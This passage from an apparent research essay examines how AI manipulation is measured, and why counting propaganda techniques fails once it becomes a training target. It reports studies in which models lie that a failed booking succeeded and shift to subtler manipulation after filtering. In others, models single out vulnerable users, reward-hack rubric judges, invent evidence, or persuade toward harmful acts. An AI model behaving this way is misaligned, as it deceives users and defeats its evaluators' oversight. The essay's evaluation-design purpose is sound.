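The size of the groups limited the policy experiments' power to detect an effect of the cues. The share of people who strengthened their belief was 1.1 percentage points higher under explicit steering, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 6 points higher.

Suppose having at least one cue in a conversation raises the chance of a strengthened belief by 10 percentage points. If every conversation had five replies and the cues were spread randomly across replies, 84 per cent of the explicitly steered conversations would contain a cue, against 37 per cent of the others. The two groups would then differ by 47 per cent of 10 points, or 4.7 points, which is inside the interval. So the data rule out a very large effect of the cues, but not a moderate one.

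The prompts also differed in more than cues, because the researchers told only the non-explicitly steered model not to deceive. The explicitly steered model may therefore have made more false claims. It may also have used appeals to guilt in place of some evidence. If evidence persuades people, having less of it could have offset the effect of the cues.

The findings on individual cues are weaker still, because the models' prompts were randomly assigned but the cues that appeared in the conversations were not. The model may have resorted to fear and guilt when people resisted its arguments. Those people would have been less likely to change their minds anyway, so the cues would look counterproductive even if they helped a little.

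The topic could also make an ineffective cue appear to work. One American question was whether to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for this will naturally question whether the news media can be trusted, which the judge may count as raising doubts about a person's environment. If Americans also happened to be easier to influence on broadcasting than on facial recognition, the cue would be associated with greater influence without causing it.

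Random labelling errors make real effects look smaller. For example, a cue might appear in 10 per cent of conversations and raise the chance of belief change by 10 points. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, 64 per cent of the conversations it flags contain the cue, as do 2 per cent of those it doesn't flag. The measured effect is then only 6.2 points. Such errors can't reverse an association, so they don't explain the negative associations for fear and guilt.

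An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people to see a reply with or without a single cue, keeping the facts, length and everything else the same. None of the large studies of AI persuasion has done this, but several have randomised the strategy that a model was told to use.

### When researchers choose the strategy at random

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people whom a model had tried to persuade and a control group. They gave each model a strategy at random, such as storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (drawing out people's experiences before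 making the case).

Giving people facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. These strategies are not techniques from the propaganda lists, and some are honest, so we can't conclude much about manipulation from this result. But it shows that using a well-known psychological method can make a model less persuasive.

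Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims that could be fact-checked, and found 466,769. Across the strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions. Claims also seem much easier to count than cues, since GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

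When models made more claims, they often made more false ones. With the information strategy, 62 per cent of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other strategies. To test whether the falsehoods themselves were persuasive, the researchers told a Llama model to make things up. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use information. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

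Under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues use, the information strategy is rational persuasion if the facts are accurate but may be manipulation if they are misrepresented. An annotator looking for loaded language or appeals to guilt could find none in either case.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) came closer to testing a list of techniques. Its 233 participants imagined choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or deciding how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. One bad product, for example, showed signs of being a scam, and another had a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

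One version was neutral and tried to help. A second, manipulative version had the hidden goal of steering people towards a particular bad option. A third version had the same hidden goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table gives people's odds of rating the bad option above the good one, relative to those of people who talked to the neutral version.

| Decision | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
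|---|---|---|
| Financial | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional | 5.52 | 5.71 |

The hidden goal made a large difference, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the list made the model more effective overall. This setup is closer to manipulation than a debate about public policy is, because the model hid its aim and pushed an option the researchers had designed to be worse for the user.

The experiment doesn't show that tactics are useless. GPT-4o can presumably use many tactics without a list, and the researchers had told both manipulative versions to consider the user's emotions and personality weaknesses. The 233 participants were split across three versions and two kinds of decision, which left only about 39 in each combination, too few to tell whether the gap between 5.24 and 7.96 was real. The decisions were also hypothetical. The experiment does show that an evaluator can't assume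 a model is harmless because nobody gave it any techniques.

### Facts, falsehoods and emphatic language

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The model argued for one of the top two candidates, chosen at random. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the models did this by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

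Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If manipulation is hidden influence, this openness counts against calling the conversations manipulative. But Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary it quotes, warn that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. People who know that a chatbot is arguing for one side may still not know which of its claims are false.

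Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* summarizes this study and the one on 707 issues as showing that the models persuade people less through psychological manipulation than by making many fact-based claims. That is a fair summary if manipulation means playing on people's emotions. But some of the claims were false, so the summary draws too sharp a distinction if manipulation includes misleading people about the facts.

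Measuring how far an AI model changes people's beliefs doesn't show whether it is talking them out of conspiracy theories or into them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says other experiments have found that AI can persuade people to adopt such beliefs.

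*AI out-persuades expert humans*, a study from Oxford, the AI Security Institute and other institutions, is the largest comparison so far between AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, the models moved opinion 8.2 points more than members of the public. They also beat the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6.

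The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they were still 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

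This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations that information matters, because people were randomly assigned to the slower AI. It doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, since the limit also changed the length and speed of the replies. But people's ratings fit the idea that information matters. With the limit, their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

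Hackenburg and colleagues also counted emphatic words in these conversations, which is the closest any of the large experiments comes to testing an item from the propaganda lists. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but was more persuasive, and adjusting for emphatic words and hedges did not reduce its advantage. A detector that responds to exaggerated language might well score the humans higher, even though they were less persuasive.

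The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If a model misleads people in this way, neither their complaints nor a count of techniques is likely to reveal it, so someone has to check the claims.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

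### Changing minds and changing behaviour

All the evidence so far for the power of information concerns what people think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also influence what people do. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Signing required a name and an email address. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, so these conversations are closer to hidden influence than those in the election experiments.

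In the second of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Several resemble items on the lists of manipulative tactics:

- *Emotional activation* aims to arouse empathy and moral outrage.
- *Anticipated regret* has people imagine how they will feel if they do nothing.
- *Commitment escalation* leads them from shared values to explicit pledges.
- *Identity labelling* tells them that they are the sort of person who acts on their values.

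In two other strategies, the model gave information about either the issue or the effect of taking action. In another, it asked people to plan when and how they would act. The eighth, a combined strategy, let the model mix all of these freely.

On average, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 points, and the best single strategy, making a plan, raised it by 21.2. This is some of the best evidence that a model with more techniques available has more influence, but with about 1,000 people per strategy, the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't count how many techniques the models actually used in each conversation.

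Information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures, where its effect was 16.2 points. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18. In the first study, which compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, it was 0.05. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8.

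The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among people who did. This might explain why the effects on attitudes and behaviour would differ. Facts may persuade an opponent, while a supporter who has never got round to signing needs prompting. An appeal to guilt could fail to change an opponent's mind but still get a supporter to sign, though this study did not test guilt separately.

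Information can sometimes be an effective way to get people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude, which was told to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

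The donors' own accounts of how they had been persuaded did little to explain the difference. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion, regret and escalating commitment, although Claude was told to use only one kind of information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. An evaluator who asked users which techniques a chatbot had used on them could therefore get a high count for any persuasive chatbot, including an honest one.

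## What goes wrong when the count becomes a target?

A company that reports a high technique count for its chatbot will want a lower one next time. It can change the chatbot's instructions, drop training examples that contain techniques, or reward the model for replies in which a detector finds none. Once the company is trying to lower the count, the count may stop tracking manipulation, even if it used to track it fairly closely.

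### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes four ways it arises, drawn from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens when someone chooses by a measure that is only partly related to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play. Likewise, a developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest technique count may get one whose manipulation the list happens to miss.

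*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range where it worked. Replies with ten techniques may usually be more manipulative than replies with two, but we can infer little from that about a model trained until it uses none.

In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a chatbot may appeal to guilt and hide a fee because it aims to make a sale. Removing the appeal would leave the aim and the hidden fee in place.

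*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who works to beat the measure. This could be a vendor who knows which phrases the detector flags or, eventually, the model itself.

How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model:

> M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For technique counts, M could be how clean a reply looks and G how honest it is, so ξ is large when a reply looks much cleaner than it is. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are extremely rare, the effect is weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of G, a higher M can go with a lower G among the top scores.

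That model assumes the goal and the discrepancy are unrelated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when extreme values of both are rare. So aiming at a measure doesn't always ruin it. The worry about technique counts is that lies and omissions create large discrepancies, and counting techniques doesn't discourage a model from producing more of them.

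### From 40 to zero

Suppose the bank whose chatbot recommends its own investment fund collects 100 of the chatbot's replies. Fifty are manipulative, and 30 of those contain a listed technique, such as an appeal to guilt. Ten harmless replies also contain one. The technique count, here the number of replies with at least one listed technique, is 40.

The bank then trains the model until a detector finds no techniques in its replies. Of the 30 manipulative replies that used a technique, 15 were manipulative only because of their wording, and these become harmless. The other 15 also manipulate by leaving out information. One of them told a customer that a good parent would not put off investing, and didn't mention that the fund charges a fee for withdrawals. After training, the reply no longer includes the remark about parents, but it still doesn't mention the fee.

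| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, with a listed technique | 30 | 0 |
| Manipulative, without one | 20 | 35 |
| Harmless, with a listed technique | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless, without one | 40 | 65 |
| Technique count | 40 | 0 |
| Manipulative replies | 50 | 35 |

The training reduced the number of manipulative replies by 15, or 30 per cent, but it reduced the count by 100 per cent. Before training, the count also helped to sort replies, because 75 per cent of those with a technique were manipulative, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. It cannot do this after training, because every reply has a count of zero, including the 35 per cent that are manipulative.

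This example assumes that the model doesn't replace the lost wording with anything. If the bank also rewards the model for selling the fund, the model may learn to leave out more facts instead, and manipulation could stay at 50 or rise.

### Training a model to stop writing propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt asked three models to write propaganda and also tried to stop them from producing it. They first instructed GPT-4o to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda. When they then asked it for propaganda, their detector classified 99 per cent of the articles as propaganda.

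They next fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral, using three methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the neutral articles and doesn't use the propaganda.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) makes the neutral article in each pair more probable relative to the propaganda.
- *Odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO) does both at once, training the model to imitate the neutral article while penalising the propaganda.

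They then gave each version 250 new theses and the original propaganda prompt.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

All three methods made a large difference. The DPO model used slightly fewer techniques than the supervised one, but the detector classified twice as many of its articles as propaganda. A developer who looked only at the technique count would have considered the two models about equal.

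The researchers checked the best result, from the ORPO model, by hand. In a blind review of 50 of its articles, one annotator judged 49 to be free of propaganda and another judged all 50 to be. Because the annotators assessed each article as a whole instead of counting techniques, their judgments are evidence that the detectors had not simply missed propaganda that was still there.

The model learned from pairs of articles rather than from the number of techniques, so the experiment isn't a pure case of training on a count. But the training and the measure weren't fully separate, because the researchers used the same article detector to sort the human-written articles into propaganda and neutral news before building the pairs, and later to score the results.

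*When Agents Persuade* doesn't test whether the new articles left out important facts. They may have left out fewer, since the prompt for the neutral examples asked for all viewpoints, but an annotator who reads only the article can't tell. The paper also doesn't measure whether the articles changed readers' minds any less. An article with 1.8 techniques could still persuade people of something false, and information alone was very persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

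### When a filter leaves the subtler manipulation

An older experiment shows a model replacing one kind of manipulation with another. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when they were told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

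The researchers then added an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge screened for harm in general rather than for a list of techniques, but the result resembles the bank's. The filter removed the behaviour it could recognise, and the reward still favoured anything that kept users from hearing about the error.

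Filtering worked better in some other tasks, so such a replacement isn't inevitable. The users were also simulated, and the main model, Llama 3 8B, is now very old.

### What newer experiments add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that leaving techniques out of the training target also has risks. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one model's campaign messages, the share containing populist rhetoric rose from 27 to 30 per cent, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.0 per cent. A developer who trains a model to please or persuade therefore has a reason to add some kind of penalty.

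In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closest to using a technique count as the target. They had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and try to convince another model, playing a sceptical juror, that the defendant was guilty. When they rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the smaller model went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. One prosecutor cited footage from a pub's surveillance camera, although all the trials took place before 1914.

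The researchers then subtracted a penalty for each of 11 forbidden strategies that an LLM judge found. Leaving out a small bonus for the right format, the reward was:

> reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

The number of forbidden strategies per trial fell by 57 per cent for one model and 55 per cent for the other, and by as much as 72 per cent when the researchers first trained the model on clean examples from a stronger one. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortions, such as false information, were harder to remove. This may be because a model can drop a coercive phrase and keep its argument, but loses the argument if it drops a false claim supporting it.

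The same judge supplied the penalty and the final score, so models could have learned to evade the judge without the score showing it. To check the judge, people reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts, some from penalised models, and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. That is reassuring, though people tend to agree with a verdict they see before giving their own. The agreement also shows only that the judge could still recognise the 11 strategies. The prosecutor was told to reveal evidence strategically, and leaving out evidence for the defence isn't one of the 11, so a prosecutor who never mentions an alibi can still have a perfect score.

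A better judge gives less unearned credit, but it doesn't fix a gap in the list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using checklists of what a good answer to a medical or scientific question should contain. With a weak judge, the model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. On medical questions, the share of newly credited items that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39 per cent at the start of training to 65 per cent by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

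Even with the strong judge, the checklists left out important faults. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded.

The evidence on sycophancy is similar. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that simple penalties can fix superficial sycophancy, such as stock phrases of agreement, but not the deeper strategies models use to agree with users. Together, these studies suggest that training against a list reduces what is on the list, and that its effect on everything else has to be measured separately.

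### Warnings, advocacy and uneven errors

In the bank's example, ten harmless replies also lost their wording. That may not matter if they merely called a low fee "fantastic", but some harmless uses of a technique are valuable. A model trained to avoid appeals to fear, repetition and black-and-white choices might turn the flood warning into something like this:

> Water levels may exceed the height of the embankment on Mill Street this evening. Residents may wish to consider their options.

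This version would have a technique count of zero but would probably leave more people in their basements. The detectors in *When Agents Persuade* misclassified ordinary earthquake reports as appeals to fear, so a model trained against such a detector could learn to avoid even calm statements of danger.

Minimizing the count would also make chatbots worse at advocacy. People ask them for help with campaign speeches, charity appeals and letters to the council, which usually contain some emotional language. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt tested whether their models still wrote propaganda, but not whether they could still write an honest, passionate speech. If a model lost both abilities, its count would fall, and a developer could report the whole drop as an improvement.

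If a detector makes more errors about one political side, training a model against it will treat the two sides unequally. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that models for detecting misinformation, a related task, were sometimes nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag a reliable right-leaning publisher as a reliable left-leaning or centrist one. The bias can also go the other way. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that detectors built on left-leaning language models were stricter about misinformation in right-leaning media, and the reverse was true of detectors built on right-leaning models.

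Neither study tested detectors of propaganda techniques, whose errors may follow a different pattern. But a similar bias would do more harm in training than in a report. A model that loses reward twice as often for harmless arguments on one side as on the other will learn to argue that side more blandly, and users who ask for help with a speech for that side will get a weaker one.

The same problem arises across languages. The multilingual detector of Piskorski and colleagues would detect nearly all the techniques in Russian text but only about three-fifths of those in Polish. Training a model against it would penalize the techniques less often in Polish replies than in Russian ones, and the final scores would not show the difference. A detector trained on newspaper prose could also mistake a dialect's ordinary idioms for loaded language. This risk is plausible but not established, and anyone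 who plans to train against a detector should test for it.

### Choosing a flattering judge

A company can also improve its score without changing the model, by rewording the judge's prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge how often six models, including itself, gave harmful answers to 400 requests. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Across these versions, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Two prompts that differed only in phrasing gave 13.3 and 33.3 per cent for the same answers.

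DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, so large differences between models can remain when the wording changes. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and GLM-5 looked worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some prompts and better with others. A company whose model is in the middle could improve its rank by choosing the right prompt, perhaps without realising it.

Changing the judge model can also change the result. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63 to 88 per cent of items. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that changing the judge moved a general benchmark score by up to four points, while repeating the test with the same judge moved it by at most about one. Consistent results from one judge are therefore weak evidence that another judge would agree.

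The choice of list can matter even more. Wei and colleagues classify appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure, and claims of scarcity as acceptable strategies, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count fear, guilt and false urgency as manipulative cues. A model trained with Wei and colleagues' penalty could appeal more to fear and guilt without being penalized, so it might score better on their list and worse on Akbulut and colleagues' list.

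Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. If judges of manipulation behave the same way, giving them a different list of techniques may produce much the same labels under new names.

### False assurance

A low score does harm if people stop looking for manipulation because of it. Williams and colleagues trained models with user feedback, then ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on them. The scores often barely changed, even though some of these models encouraged users to take drugs or commit theft.

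A model can have a low average rate of manipulation and still behave badly with a few people. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate answers. Even if it manipulated every user who would reward harmful advice, its average rate would be about 2 per cent, and a test without such users could produce a rate of zero.

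Safety training made the test scores more misleading. When Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, the models scored better on the standard tests, but the added examples did little to reduce harmful advice in conversations resembling therapy.

### Keeping the count out of training

Developers can still use a technique count, provided they don't train on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the argument with a calculation. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a good one. A test passes 90 per cent of good models and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good.

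If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and bad models can easily learn to, nearly all of them will. A passing model then has only the original 10 per cent chance of being good. The essay compares this with finding a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The test works well on a street corner, but not if a poster has announced the sentence and a prize of a million pounds, because people will look up the answer.

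Holding back the test isn't always the better choice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, points out that training on a test can also produce more good models. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

> odds that a model that passes is good = odds before the test × (share of good models that pass ÷ share of bad models that pass)

With the test held back, the odds are 10/90 × 0.9/0.1, or even. If training on the test made the test useless but raised the share of good models to 60 per cent, the developer would do better to train on it. The bank faced the same trade-off. Training reduced the number of manipulative replies from 50 to 35, which may have been worthwhile, but the bank then needed another way to find the remaining 35.

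A count held back in this way is informative only if three conditions hold. First, it has to separate good models from bad ones well. The first essay concedes that if 1 per cent of models are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is good to only 2 per cent. Second, the developer must not have trained on something very similar, such as another list with most of the same techniques. Third, the developer can't consult the count too often, because picking the highest-scoring of a hundred versions also makes the count a target.

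*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that training a model against a detector is least likely to lead to evasion when the detector is highly accurate and the training keeps the model close to an honest one.

The developer can also check during training whether the count is becoming a worse measure of manipulation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method for checklists in which two judges score the model's answers every 20 training steps, using questions unlike those it is training on. One judge supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from another company. If the first judge's scores rise much faster than the second's, the model is probably learning to get high scores from that judge rather than to give better answers.

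For technique counts, fresh labels from people would be a better comparison than a second LLM judge, which may miss the same things as the first. The annotators should work without seeing the detector's verdicts, and they need to know the chatbot's instructions and the facts it could have mentioned, or they will miss the same omissions as the detector. They should also differ in their politics. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found in experiments that people on the left and the right both tended to overlook bias in statements they agreed with.

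Above all, the annotators have to read replies in which the detector found nothing, because after the bank's training these include all 35 manipulative replies. If annotators who knew about the fund's fees read ten replies chosen at random, they would have about a 1.3 per cent chance (0.65 to the tenth power) of finding no manipulation.

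## What should be measured besides techniques?

Annotators could find the manipulation left in the bank's chatbot because they knew about the fund's fees, which they would not have learned from a longer list of techniques. The claim an evaluator wants to make determines what else they need to know. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for AI evaluation on this idea and quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

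### Start from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning ability. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In their example, a model's success at solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

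Suppose an evaluator claims that a chatbot appeals to guilt in 9 per cent of its replies about savings. This is a claim about a criterion, so the evaluator only has to show that the labels are right and the replies representative. If the evaluator also claims that the chatbot tries to manipulate customers, that is a claim about a construct, and it requires further evidence that the count tracks manipulation.

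| Claim | Suitable measure | What a technique count adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses certain language | A technique count, checked by people on the model's own replies | It is the measure |
| The model tries to manipulate | Tests in which the evaluator knows the model's aim and the relevant facts | Suggests which replies to read first and describes the model's style |
| The model succeeds | A randomised study of people's beliefs and choices | A possible explanation for an effect, if the study also varies the techniques |
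| The model causes harm | People's losses compared with a control group, and incidents after release | Very little, except as a clue to what caused a known incident |

There is no agreed standard for manipulation to check a technique count against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out this check, known as criterion validity, because loss of control has no agreed standard either.

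Evaluators can still compare several imperfect measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weakly correlated. One well-known bias test's rankings were closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

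That last result suggests that two technique counts made by LLM judges may agree only because both use a judge. A better check would have the judge count techniques and rate emotional style, and have informed people decide which replies are manipulative. If the judge's counts correlated at 0.8 with its style ratings but only 0.3 with the people's decisions, the counts would mostly be measuring style.

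### Willingness to persuade

A model can try to persuade someone without using any listed technique. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) to count attempts to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as content apparently meant to form, strengthen or change a person's beliefs or intentions, whether or not it works.

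APE has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder. The researchers tell the tested model to persuade a user that a statement is right. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. Another copy of GPT-4o decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a separate tool identifies refusals. Conversations normally last three rounds.

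Every model in a 2025 study tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 clearly harmful ones, although it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safeguards against helping with a crime evidently did not cover persuading someone else to commit one.

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for newer models.

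| Model and setting | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, standard prompt | Almost all |
| Gemini 3 Pro, milder prompt | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning effort | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning effort | About 25% |

The milder prompt left out two sentences, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. For Gemini 3 Pro, changing the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, made a much larger difference than changing the prompt. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single figure for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the reasoning effort.

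The judge in APE is more dependable than most judges that look for techniques. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84 per cent of messages, with a kappa of 0.66, in a sample that left out the easy cases of outright refusal. When Kowal and colleagues tried five judges on the same conversations, GPT-4o's rate of harmful attempts varied only between 56 and 65 per cent. The human annotators agreed least about harmless facts (their kappa was 0.15), perhaps because informing someone of a fact looks much like persuading them of it.

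The judge was far worse at identifying how intensely a model had been told to persuade. For GPT-4o's messages, the judge's accuracy fell from 86 per cent on the coarsest scale to 2 per cent on a 100-step scale, where it favoured certain numbers, such as 85. This is a reason to distrust scores for the intensity of manipulation, such as the 0-to-10 ratings in *CogManip*.

APE measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. It does not show what a model does without one, and Kowal and colleagues say that detecting covert persuasion, such as slowly building a user's trust, requires other tests. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a small Qwen model without the instruction. The model did not try to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, even when the researchers altered its internal activity to push it towards an "evil" personality. Because the model was small, this result is weak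 evidence about the most capable models.

APE also does not distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation, since it counts an honest argument for cake over pie as an attempt to persuade. Once APE has shown that a model will try to persuade, a technique count could help by describing how the model argues.

### Hidden aims, missing facts and second thoughts

El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Carroll and colleagues, who describe four aspects of AI manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An evaluator who writes the chatbot's instructions controls the incentives and can test for covertness directly.

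For the bank's chatbot, the evaluator could run the same customer scripts twice, once with an instruction to sell the bank's fund and once without. If the chatbot recommends the fund in 70 of 100 conversations with the instruction and in 20 of 100 without it, the instruction is affecting its advice. The scripted customer then asks whether the chatbot has any reason to favour the fund, and the evaluator records whether it admits that it was told to sell the fund, dodges the question or denies it. At least one version of the test should not tell the chatbot to keep this secret, because otherwise the test partly measures whether it obeys the order for secrecy.

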